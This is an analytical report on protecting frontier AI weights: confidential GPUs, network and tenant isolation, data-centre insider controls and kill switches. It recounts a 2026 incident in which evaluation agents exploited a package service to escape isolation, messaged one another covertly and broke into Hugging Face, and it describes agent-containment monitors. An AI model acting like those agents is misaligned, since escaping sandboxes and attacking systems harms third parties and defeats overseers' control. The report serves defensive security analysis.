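| SpaceXAI with Dell | In use, according to NVIDIA | SpaceXAI's weights and customers' data | Vendor's claim, without technical detail |
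| Cohere's Model Vault | Planned (October 2026) | Models and data | None yet |
| CoreWeave's extension to Rubin | Planned (October 2026) | Customers' models and data | None yet |

### OpenAI's plans, team and statements

OpenAI's most specific public plan, client-side encryption for ChatGPT, also concerns messages. It announced this goal while fighting an order to hand over 20 million user chats in a copyright lawsuit with the New York Times. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, OpenAI wanted future conversations to be inaccessible "to anyone else, even OpenAI". The article estimates about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services that process messages inside a trusted execution environment by mid-2027.

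OpenAI also described an exception in which automated systems would look for safety problems and a small group of vetted staff might see the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. According to the article, this probably cannot work as a firm limit, because a company that can read messages meeting certain criteria can also widen the criteria. The exception would not weaken the protection of weights as long as the approved software could release only the flagged messages.

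OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, an undated job notice, describes a core security team called Trusted Computing and Cryptography. The team's work includes key management and trusted hardware "from boot measurements to GPU confidential computation". The person hired would help design secure chips with OpenAI's silicon teams and with foundries, the factories that make chips. The hire would also deploy systems using TPMs, secure boot and several trusted execution environments, including Intel's SGX, AMD's SEV and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

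The job notice shows that OpenAI pays people to work on its first measure, which is more than it promised in its 2024 post. The notice doesn't show how far they have got. It mentions GPUs only when describing the team, and all the technologies it lists for deployment are for CPUs or whole servers. A job notice also describes work a company wants done, some of which it may not have started.

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) is vaguer. It says that for projects such as Stargate, its data-centre programme, OpenAI works with partners to adopt "zero-trust architectures and hardware-backed security solutions". Zero trust means checking every user and machine instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. "Hardware-backed" could equally mean GPU attestation or a security chip that checks how a server starts. The post also mentions "cryptographic protections" without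 saying what they protect.

Indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI was probably not using confidential computing on Grace Blackwell racks in April 2026, unless it had early access. daily.dev's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud collaborate to advance agentic and physical AI*, a summary of the companies' announcement at a Google conference, mentions that OpenAI runs ChatGPT on GB300 systems. IT-Online covered the same announcement in April 2026. NVIDIA's support for confidential computing on Grace Blackwell racks, which include GB300 racks, came with the October launch. This evidence doesn't cover OpenAI's other machines or what it has done since April.

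None of these documents states whether OpenAI trains or serves its models under GPU confidential computing, and it may do so without saying so publicly. A privacy service has to publish details about its system so that users' devices can check it before they send a message. A company protecting its own weights only needs to verify the protection for itself, and it may not want attackers to know which machines lack it.

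### The Jalapeño chip

OpenAI is now designing its own chip, so it can do more than ask chip makers for better security. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that it would work with the chip company Broadcom to deploy accelerators drawing 10 gigawatts of power by the end of 2029. OpenAI (2026) unveiled the first, an inference chip called Jalapeño, the following June. Engineering samples were already running a version of OpenAI's coding model in the lab, and OpenAI plans the first deployment by the end of 2026.

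Some of these chips will go into data centres belonging to Microsoft and other partners. OpenAI wanted trusted computing in 2024 for this situation, where its weights are on machines in someone else's building. Neither announcement mentions attestation, encrypted memory or confidential computing, and both concentrate on speed, energy use and cost. The chip may still have these features, since a launch announcement need not list them, but the technical report that OpenAI promises is about performance.

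OpenAI calls Jalapeño a "blank-slate design", which helps if the company wants strong protection. Gu and colleagues attributed many of the H100's leaks to NVIDIA's need to add security to older software. OpenAI has less old software to accommodate, and could in principle have designed encrypted commands and transfers from the start. It would also have to protect the links between chips, for which OpenAI and Broadcom chose Ethernet, the ordinary standard for computer networks. Encryption for Ethernet already exists, and CoreWeave uses one form, MACsec, on the network that connects its sites. It is unclear whether such encryption would be fast enough between chips that share a model.

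Controlling the chip would also change whom OpenAI has to trust. If OpenAI issued Jalapeño's keys, firmware and reference values itself, as NVIDIA does for its GPUs, it could verify a machine in Microsoft's data centre without having to trust NVIDIA. It would still have to trust Broadcom, the factory and the processor that hosts the accelerator.

The same control would be a drawback for ChatGPT's users. If OpenAI wants to assure them that even OpenAI can't read their messages, a report signed with keys that OpenAI issued is poor evidence, because OpenAI could certify a machine that leaks messages. Apple requires two roots of trust from independent vendors, and OpenAI could similarly have Broadcom or another company vouch for part of the system. However, this would bring back some of the dependence on outsiders that OpenAI's own chip had removed.

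### Whether the post influenced vendors

NVIDIA had already built confidential GPUs when OpenAI called for them. The list of posts in NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* dates the private preview of the H100 feature to July 2023 and general access to 25 April 2024, eight days before OpenAI published its proposals. In May 2023, NVIDIA was already advertising the technology as a way to protect AI models.

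The post could have influenced later products, but chip design is slow. OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months to go from initial design to being ready to manufacture, and believes this was the fastest development of any advanced custom chip. Customers had Blackwell GPUs by mid-2025, so NVIDIA had probably settled most of their security hardware before May 2024. Rubin is the first generation that the post could plausibly have changed much, though NVIDIA could have changed its software sooner.

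Vendors had other reasons to invest. NVIDIA wanted to sell GPUs to companies that keep their data in-house, Google wanted to sell Gemini to the same companies, and Apple needed to keep a promise to its users. OpenAI also wasn't the only source of frontier developers' demand for secure weights. RAND's study recommended confidential computing in the same month as OpenAI's proposals, and by the time NVIDIA launched a product for frontier developers in October 2026, several of them needed one.

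OpenAI is more likely to have influenced NVIDIA as a customer than through a blog post. According to the job notice, the new architect will work with hardware vendors and align their innovations with OpenAI's requirements. Such talks are private and may have begun before May 2024, so the post may have only made public what OpenAI was already telling its suppliers.

One way to look for the post's influence is to see what happened to a request that went beyond what NVIDIA was already selling. The clearest example is binding weights to particular GPUs. NVIDIA's published procedures for virtual machines and containers still leave this to the developer.

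## Isolating networks and tenants

Binding weights to particular GPUs would make a stolen copy useless on other hardware. OpenAI's second measure concerns how someone could steal the weights, whether over a network, through another customer's share of the same infrastructure, or with help from the provider's staff.

OpenAI described its own research network in June 2024, a month after the proposals. Two years later, its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI has been rebuilding its network boundaries since then, and NVIDIA has released software and hardware for containing agents.

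### The trouble with "airgap"

Strictly, an airgapped computer or network has no connection to any other. OpenAI accepted that separating networks is a powerful protection, and gave the control systems of critical infrastructure as an example. But it called "airgap" an "underspecified term" that plays down the compromises involved in AI services, which need connections to be useful.

The word "airgap" is ambiguous, though OpenAI didn't spell this out. It describes a computer in a locked room with no network cable, but people also commonly use it for the GPT-4 system that Microsoft built for US intelligence agencies, which users reach over a government network. A thief would have to get into the room to reach the isolated computer, but could start an attack on the GPT-4 system from a single user's account. The word also doesn't specify how software updates get in, where the machines send their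 logs, or who can administer them from outside.

OpenAI asked for "flexible network isolation", which would let AI systems work offline, cut off from the internet and any other network the developer doesn't trust. The aim is to prevent attackers from connecting to the systems and sending the model weights out. OpenAI conceded that this doesn't suit internet-facing tools and proposed it for the most sensitive workloads.

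The same rule has to cover the management network, which engineers use to restart failed machines, install updates and read error logs. If the training machines cannot reach the internet but the engineers' management console can, an intruder who takes over the console may be able to copy a disk or rewrite the firewall's rules. The training machines are therefore only as isolated as the console. OpenAI wrote that because managing computing infrastructure requires access to it, management networks should have similar properties to the networks they serve.

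Developers could use the word "flexible" to excuse a weak design. Anyone can check a strict airgap by looking for cables and radios. To check the flexible isolation OpenAI proposes, a developer has to list every path between the protected network and the outside, including indirect paths through several other systems, and show that weights can't travel along any of them. This is a better test for a system that people use, but it is easy to miss a path, as OpenAI found in 2026.

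### Other customers and the provider's engineers

Infrastructure providers save money by having several tenants share a network, a storage system or even a single machine. OpenAI wanted designs that "eliminate classes of vulnerabilities" through which an attacker with access to one tenant could reach the weights of another. Providers would have to design their systems so that a whole type of flaw could no longer expose anyone's weights, rather than rely on prompt repairs alone.

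Two flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a GPU, show why the distinction matters. The security company Wiz found both and disclosed one in September 2024 and the other in July 2025. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a program that breaks out of its container may be able to reach everything else there. Either flaw could let a malicious container take over the machine it runs on. An attacker could have rented a small share of a machine, run such a container and read other customers' files, including any unencrypted weights.

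NVIDIA fixed both flaws, but the second came to light in the same software about ten months after the first. A provider that separates its customers only with containers is exposed if someone else finds another such flaw before NVIDIA does. If each tenant has a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container is still inside their own virtual machine and needs another flaw to get out. Renting a whole machine costs more, but no other tenants run on it. Even then, tenants usually share the provider's storage, login and management systems.

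The provider's engineers pose a different problem because they have legitimate access, and a login system can't distinguish an engineer from an intruder using the engineer's credentials. Encryption that keeps weights unreadable on the host addresses part of this problem. The rest depends on how many engineers can log in to a customer's machines, whether a second person has to approve the access, and whether the customer finds out.

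### OpenAI's research network in June 2024

OpenAI built its research environment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used Kubernetes to manage the workloads. It called its description of the setup a "current snapshot", so the details date from mid-2024 and may have changed since.

OpenAI's network blocked outgoing connections by default. Workloads could contact only the outside addresses that OpenAI had put on an allowlist. To keep the list short, OpenAI made extensive use of private links, which connect to cloud services such as storage without going over the internet. It used them for the storage that held research weights. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI added gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a container and the machine's operating system.

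OpenAI also built a service called AccessManager to control what its own employees could reach. Suppose a researcher needs to read the storage that holds a new model's weights:

1. The researcher searches for that storage in AccessManager, and GPT-4 suggests a role that gives access to it. A narrow role is better than a broad one that also opens things the researcher doesn't need.
2. AccessManager sends the request to the approvers named in the policy for that role. For weights, more than one person has to approve.
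3. The researcher gets access for a limited period and loses it at the end unless someone renews it.

If a hacker steals this researcher's password a month later, it will probably no longer give access to the weights. If the theft happens during the approved period, AccessManager offers much less protection, because the intruder has the same rights as the researcher. The network then has to stop the intruder from sending out a copy of the weights. OpenAI didn't publish how many approvals it required or how long they lasted.

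These controls cover theft by or through a developer's own researchers, which the May proposals left out. The record on the second measure itself is mixed.

| Proposal of May 2024 | What OpenAI described in June 2024 | How far it met the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive systems can work offline | An allowlist for outgoing traffic; private links to storage | Partly, since some internet destinations stayed open |
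| Management networks have similar isolation | Limited access to the systems that deploy changes; several approvals for new code | Unclear, since OpenAI didn't describe the management network |
| Weights have no route out | The allowlist, access approvals and detection methods that OpenAI kept secret | Partly, since OpenAI mentioned no limit on volume |
| Other tenants cannot reach the weights | Access rules within OpenAI's own environment | Not shown |
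| The provider's engineers cannot reach the weights | No specific control | Not shown; logins and access to the storage relied on Azure |

OpenAI also allowed itself some flexibility by introducing its list of protections for weights with "may include". It wrote that research sometimes makes exceptions vital, with other controls to compensate. OpenAI was honest about how a research lab works, but outsiders can't tell how many exceptions there were.

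### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An allowlist restricts where data can go but not how much can leave. If the list includes a code-sharing website, a thief with an account there could upload the weights to it, and the firewall would allow the transfer. A rate limit would slow that upload because it applies to every destination, including permitted ones.

Copying out a model whose weights fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the network limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, the same copy takes about 11.6 days. A security team is unlikely to stop a 13-minute theft, but has a fair chance of noticing one that lasts well over a week.

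RAND warned that a thief can shorten that time by compressing the weights to four bits each or, for some designs, by taking only a quarter of them. If the original weights use 16 bits each, the times change as follows.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original file | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 11.6 days |
| A four-bit copy | 250 GB | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2.9 days |
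| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 50 seconds | 17 hours |

A developer should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing. The limit also has to apply to the total outgoing traffic. If each of 50 machines is allowed to send 1 megabyte per second, a thief who controls them all can remove the terabyte in less than six hours.

An attacker can also get around the rate limit by copying the weights slowly. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the theft takes about 116 days but is easier to hide among ordinary traffic. A steady 1 megabyte per second adds up to 2.6 terabytes in 30 days, enough for two and a half copies of the weights. To stop slow copying, the developer also needs to cap the total transferred over weeks or months, or to recognise weights in the traffic. Network controls can't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so guards have to prevent that.

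How much a limit of one megabyte per second would hinder legitimate users depends on what they send. It allows roughly 170,000 words of English per second, which seems ample for a research network, but images and video would use it up much faster. Developers also sometimes have to move the weights, for example from the training site to the machines that serve customers, and the limit would make them wait 11.6 days too. They would need a faster route for approved transfers, which a thief would then try to use.

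### The escape of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and in August it published a technical report on the incident. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. An internal research prototype did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

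The test environment had no direct internet connection, but agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get out of the environment. They then used login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the agents were trying to get the test's answers.

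When one agent tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's firewall blocked it. The agent then went through the package service, which it had permission to use. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access "proved insufficient when workloads can reach and exploit shared services". OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated", but it was isolated only in the sense that no single step led outside, so the term was as underspecified as "airgap".

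Isolation between workloads also failed. The agents were working on separate tasks and had no approved way to communicate, but they all used the package service, and for a time OpenAI had given many of them the same credentials for it. They used the service to leave one another messages and share what they had found. All these workloads belonged to OpenAI, so this was not a breach between customers, but customers who share a service could be exposed in much the same way.

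Hugging Face suffered something closer to the cross-tenant attack that OpenAI had warned about. The agents started with ordinary users' credentials and got into Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 production workers, gained the equivalent of administrator rights over a connected cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI also had warnings. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service, and an internal team had seen disallowed access around that time. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. It took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws it knew about. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

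OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it the next day, about 12 days after that second escape. A terabyte would take slightly less time to transfer out at 1 megabyte per second. The comparison is rough, because the agents weren't taking weights and OpenAI had no reason to watch for a file of that size. But it suggests that even a strict rate limit would have given OpenAI too little time to respond at the speed it managed that month.

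The incident is weaker evidence about outside thieves, because OpenAI had deliberately placed capable hacking agents inside the network and let them run code, whereas an intruder would first have to get in. But an intruder who got in through a stolen account or a poisoned software package could have looked for the same route, and OpenAI now expects attackers to use groups of agents like these.

### Rebuilding the boundary

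OpenAI's hardening plan reverses some assumptions in the 2024 design. OpenAI had praised private links for removing routes to the internet. The plan now lists them, along with shared services and cloud infrastructure, as possible indirect ways out. Private links still keep traffic off the internet, but a workload may be able to use the service at the other end as a relay.

In 2024, OpenAI used gVisor for some higher-risk tasks. It now requires all high-risk or untrusted code written by models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach. Each of these workloads also has two independent layers of network control, one around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. OpenAI is adding safeguards to prevent a compromised workload from changing its own network boundary. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services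 that agents can still use.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, sets the goal that compromising one workload or supporting service in the new network should not, by itself, open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. In July, flaws in the package service had opened such a route. OpenAI also plans to have its own models test the network's boundaries regularly, because a harmless-looking configuration change can open a gap in a previously secure network.

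High-risk workloads may no longer have any direct or indirect access to the live internet, but some will still be able to use a service that provides cached web content. This is safer than an open connection only if agents cannot use the service to send data out. In May, agents used an earlier web-cache service, which was supposed to control their access, to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there.

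The plan also includes "volumetric detection", which looks for unusual amounts of outgoing data. This would address the weakness of an allowlist, but it only raises an alarm and doesn't cap the traffic. The warnings in June showed that an alarm helps only if somebody stops the workload, so OpenAI is also building tools to shut down evaluations quickly across the company.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one. In mid-August, OpenAI reported that a significant number were still paused and that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". By then it had only "started implementing" the stronger requirements.

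The work was still incomplete in late September. OpenAI again paused training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools while it closed gaps in its network restrictions, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents to prevent incidents*. The pause was disruptive but reasonable, and it suggests that OpenAI now takes doubts about its network boundary more seriously than the on-call staff did in June. Because gaps remained, the August plan is better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of how secure its network has become.

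### NVIDIA's OpenShell and Sentry

NVIDIA announced its own approach, the Open Agent Safety Platform, on 28 September 2026. It combines OpenShell, open-source software that confines agents, with Sentry, a monitor that runs on separate hardware. NVIDIA argues that an agent can work around rules inside the application it runs in, so the limits have to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

An agent under OpenShell works in a sandbox whose only network connection is through a separate program called the supervisor, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. Suppose a company wants an agent to read invoices but not change them. The supervisor checks the agent's requests against the company's policy, passing on a request to read an invoice but blocking an attempt to overwrite it. The supervisor can also handle passwords on the agent's behalf,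 so the agent has none to share or misuse.

Another component, the policy prover, uses formal logic to check that a policy never permits more than a limit the organisation has set. This can catch a rule that is accidentally too broad. It doesn't prove that the software enforcing the rule is free of flaws, and software flaws let the agents out in July.

Sentry is a second barrier in case the first one fails. It runs outside the system where the agent works, on NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a data processing unit with its own processor. According to NVIDIA, Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its sandbox, though HotHardware noted that the company had given few details about this. If it works, containing an agent would no longer depend on a human decision like the one in June, when OpenAI's staff investigated an alert but let the test continue. Sentry would still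 have to detect a forbidden action, and the agents' route went through a service they were allowed to use.

On 21 October, NVIDIA (2026) described the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a fuller design for data centres. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, models run on Vera Rubin systems, agents use their tools on Vera CPUs, and Sentry monitors from the BlueField units. Separating the models from the tools should also help protect weights, because an agent that escapes its sandbox isn't already on the machine that holds them.

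Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told reporters that the platform "could have stopped the breach" of Hugging Face if AI labs had used it early on to test models, according to ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*. The claim is partly plausible, because keeping credentials away from the agents would have made it harder for them to share access. But the agents needed software packages for their work, so any policy would have had to let them contact the package service. OpenAI had restricted the requests they could make to that service in early July, and they found another flaw within days. A narrower policy might have stopped the agents, or Sentry might have spotted the unusual traffic, but nobody has shown this by rerunning the test.

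Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also thought the platform would have caught the agents sooner, though he said people should treat his view with caution. The Romanian news report *OpenAI nu a intrat în consorțiul Nvidia cu peste 100 de companii*, published by Financiarul, quotes him and adds that he had sold his company to NVIDIA that month.

OpenAI is involved in the project, but the extent of its involvement is hard to measure. More than 100 organisations publicly joined, including Anthropic but not OpenAI. Financiarul, citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI supports NVIDIA's work and is collaborating with it on agent security, including OpenShell, while developing its own protections. HotHardware attributes the absence of OpenAI and several other companies to competition with NVIDIA in AI chips. That may be a factor, since OpenAI is designing Jalapeño, but it doesn't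 explain why OpenAI would still help with the software.

The difference between the two products may matter more. OpenShell is open source and can run on other companies' processors, so OpenAI could adapt it for mixed hardware. Sentry is proprietary and works only on NVIDIA's hardware. If OpenAI relied on Sentry, it would depend on NVIDIA to contain its agents as well as to attest its GPUs. Collaboration on OpenShell doesn't show that OpenAI runs its own research agents inside it.

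Neither product does much to stop a provider's engineer from stealing the weights. They restrict what an agent can do, and the organisation that deploys the agent writes the rules, as Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out. Sentry may even increase the number of people a developer has to trust, because it inspects agents' requests and responses. If the infrastructure provider runs the BlueField units, its staff could presumably gain a new way to read that traffic unless the developer controls who can read Sentry's records.

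## Physical and operational security of data centres

OpenAI's third measure deals with insiders who can physically reach the machines and might steal or alter weights, or shut down the service. OpenAI listed conventional controls and named three areas for research: supply-chain verification, remote kill switches and tamper-evident systems.

OpenAI has since said how it intends to secure its data centres but has published few details of what it has installed. The most detailed requirements come from the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, and the US government is still working on its own.

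### What each conventional control stops

| Control | Insider act it should stop | How an insider could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Fortification | Letting an accomplice in, or passing hardware out, through a side door | Using the main entrance with a valid badge |
| Access controls | Entering a room the job doesn't require, or lending someone a badge | Misusing a room the job does require |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Working on a server unobserved | Making the theft look like a repair |
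| Ban on data-bearing devices | Copying weights to a phone or portable drive | Hiding a very small drive, or taking one of the site's own disks |
| Destruction of media | Taking home a disk marked as faulty | Swapping the disk before it reaches the shredder |
| Two-person rule | Any of these acts by one person alone | Recruiting the second person |

Repairs are the best cover for most of these acts, and AI data centres need many repairs. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that hardware at the largest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly. Technicians therefore constantly have legitimate reasons to open servers and remove parts. To catch a swapped disk, a site has to record each disk's serial number when it leaves the server and again at the shredder.

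Thiergart and colleagues would put every machine that can reach the weights inside a "Red Zone", a windowless enclosure based on the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from following another in. At least two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times, and everyone else, including suppliers' engineers, needs a constant escort.

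Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes where protected material lies in the open, or within 15 where staff lock it away. That could interrupt an attack on a server's memory such as WireTap, which can take up to 45 minutes, but a technician authorised to be there would not set off the alarm.

Two-person rules work best when the pairs change. Suppose a site has 200 technicians, two of whom work for a foreign intelligence service. They form one of 19,900 possible pairs. If the site draws 30 random pairs a day, the two spies will work together about once every 22 months on average, whereas a fixed pairing could put them together every day. Monitoring has to cover that rare shift, and on this point the draft by Thiergart and colleagues is in tension with OpenAI's list. It bans cameras, microphones and conferencing equipment from Red Zones because they can leak secrets, and relies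 instead on motion sensors, which can't distinguish a theft from a repair.

Ordinary data centres often install these controls badly. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade body for companies that sell security equipment, puts security at around 5% of construction costs and says that builders under pressure often cut it first. It also describes cameras meant to recognise faces that were mounted 18 feet up. The association's members profit from bigger security budgets, but anyone can check whether a camera is badly placed. The data-centre association AFCOM reports that 84% of survey respondents had changed their physical security requirements within the past one to two years.

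A developer that rents space usually depends on the operator for physical and operational security. The British government guidance *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (NPSA, 2023) advises operators to give customers the security details under a non-disclosure agreement during the tender process. OpenAI may therefore know much more about its partners' buildings than it can publish.

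### Checking hardware between factory and rack

An insider can also work for a supplier. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install back doors, and that the rush for AI hardware has left the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. Buyers have little leverage over the few companies that make the main components, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026).

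When an accelerator arrives, attestation should show whether it is counterfeit or its firmware has been altered, and the developer can compare the chip's certificate with the supplier's shipping list. Neither check detects an extra component soldered to the server's motherboard. To find such additions, Thiergart and colleagues call for X-raying critical components, testing them electrically and analysing their materials, before they enter service and periodically afterwards.

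OpenAI wants buyers to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling is a good way to find a fault that every chip shares, but a poor way to find a few altered chips. If someone has tampered with 10 accelerators in a delivery of 100,000, inspecting a random 1% gives only about a 10% chance of finding even one. Inspecting 10% raises the chance to about 65%.

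Inspecting everything would delay expensive machines and produce false alarms. A manufacturer may switch to a different capacitor halfway through production, so a mismatch between an X-ray and the reference image is often harmless. Replacement parts need the same checks, so inspections would be constant at a site where hardware fails every day.

Even a thorough inspection of the finished product would probably miss a back door in a chip's circuits. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection. They ask chip makers to guard against tampering from the design stage onwards. The US government has a programme of trusted chip factories, but private companies can use it only when working on a government contract.

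### Cutting the network, erasing keys and wiping data

OpenAI wanted remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data after unauthorised access or a suspected compromise. Remote control is useful because the people on site may be suspects. Isolating a data centre and wiping its data are very different actions, and a third option is to erase only the encryption keys.

Wiping is slow because the disks must overwrite everything they hold. Suppose a site stores 10 petabytes on 500 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, and each disk can write 250 megabytes per second. Even if all 500 work at once, the wipe takes about 22 hours. Solid-state drives are faster, but an intruder can still preserve a drive's contents by pulling the drive out before the wipe finishes.

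If a data centre encrypts 10 petabytes of data on its disks with a single 32-byte key, deleting that key takes a fraction of a second and makes all the data unreadable. This works even on a disk that has already been stolen, provided the thief has not copied the key.

If the servers are running, the switch has to clear their memory or cut their power as well as erase the key from the disks' key store, because the servers still hold readable weights and may have their own copies of the key.

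| Action | What it stops | What it leaves | Recovery from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the network | Theft over the network and an outside intruder's commands | Disks that a technician can carry away; readable weights in running servers | Reconnect the network |
| Erasing keys | Reading the encrypted files, including stolen copies | Readable weights in memory until someone clears it or cuts the power | Restore the key from an offline copy and reload the weights |
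| Wiping data | Recovering the files from those disks, even with the key | Copies elsewhere and disks removed in time | Copy everything back from another site |

A saboteur could use any of these switches to take the service down. Remote control of the machines is already a weak point. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart the machine or change its firmware remotely. Guo and Tomlinson list leaked credentials and insecure interfaces among its known weaknesses. An intruder who takes over thousands of these controllers can already shut down a data centre for hours. With a switch that erases keys, the intruder could also cause the permanent loss of a model.

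Keeping a spare key offline prevents that loss. Several people could each hold part of it, as certificate authorities do with their most important keys. A spare key is easier to protect than a second copy of the weights. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training so that it can resume after a failure, are also portable copies of the model. But with a spare key, erasure is no longer final, and a thief who has the encrypted files has a reason to target the people who hold the parts.

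A second approver makes sabotage harder. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise sensitive operations on weights or their keys, presumably including erasure. This slows the response in an emergency. A sensible compromise would be to let one person cut the network, since reconnecting it is easy, but require two to erase keys.

People may also hesitate to press a shutdown switch when a mistake would be expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation says the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert, even though stopping it would have cost far less than shutting down a site.

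### Detecting tampering and responding to it

OpenAI wanted tamper-evident systems that could isolate the data centre or wipe data on their own, which requires a sensor and an automatic response. A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a server only when somebody inspects it, and by then the model weights may have been stolen.

A sensor could detect that someone has lifted a server's lid or drilled through its case. A small security chip would then erase the keys and cut the power to the rest of the machine. The chip needs its own battery, because an intruder would otherwise unplug the server first. Thiergart and colleagues want this protection to cover the accelerator's computing cores and memory as well as its key store, because those parts hold the weights in readable form. They leave the choice of mechanism to each organisation and list as an open question whether suitable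 accelerators will be available in time.

False alarms would be frequent at the scale of an AI data centre. If a site has 10,000 servers and each server's sensor misfires once in ten years, the site gets 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. At that rate, erasing the whole site's keys after each alarm would make the site unusable, but erasing only the affected server's keys is tolerable because the server can obtain new ones after an inspection.

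Repairs cause a harder problem. Technicians have to be able to open servers without destroying the keys every time, so the system needs a maintenance mode. A dishonest technician would wait for a legitimate repair, or damage a server so that it needs one. Moving the weights off the machine before maintenance would remove most of the danger, but the technician could still leave something in the server, so staff would have to inspect it again before returning any keys to it.

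### What OpenAI has promised and reportedly changed

In March 2025, OpenAI said it was working with partners on physical safeguards for its expanding infrastructure, including "advanced access controls" and "comprehensive security monitoring". It also mentioned securing its hardware supply chain, but gave no details of inspections, kill switches or tamper sensors.

Two months later, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with foreign governments that includes data centres abroad. In the programme's security terms, which link to the 2024 proposals, the company promised that nobody would gain access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. It also promised to invest in physical security and defences against insiders.

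The approval rule is the most specific promise, but it may not cover an electrician who can enter the building without an account on OpenAI's systems. It also can't stop a host government from sending in the police. OpenAI's best protection against that is another of its terms, a risk review before each new model goes to a site, because a model that is never sent to a country can't be stolen there. OpenAI acknowledged that some advanced models might be unsuitable for certain locations.

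The best evidence of actual changes is a July 2025 Financial Times report. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had introduced biometric access controls, tightened the rules for entering data centres and hired security experts. The newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI told the newspaper it was "investing heavily" in security and wasn't responding to a particular breach. The reported changes are all among the conventional measures on OpenAI's list.

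### Richard Ho's kill switch

OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, called for kill switches in September 2025 to guard against the model itself, whereas the 2024 proposal was about people who might steal or sabotage a model. He told a conference that current safety software assumes someone can pull the plug, and that he wanted to make sure that was possible because "the models are really devious", according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*.

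Ho proposed real-time kill switches in the system that coordinates a cluster's work, and sensors in the chips to detect abnormal patterns of computing and memory use. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*, describes the switches as a way to halt operations immediately.

Stopping a thief and stopping a misbehaving model need different designs. Erasing the key to a stored file prevents a thief from reading it, but a misbehaving model would keep running on the weights already in memory. Ho's switch has to stop the computation, and the model's owner may want to keep the weights to find out what went wrong. The model must also be unable to tamper with the switch. OpenAI's agents took administrator-level control of an internal service in July 2026, so a switch that depended on similar software could fail when OpenAI needed it.

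Ho presented proposals, and neither account of his talk describes a working switch. In August 2026, US legislators were increasing their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents at several AI companies, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### Specifications for high-security sites

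Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026 to help AI companies reach RAND's SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They began with requirements that take years to meet, because a company can't quickly add shielding to a finished building or security features to a finished chip. They want companies to be able to turn on full SL5 security within six months of deciding to.

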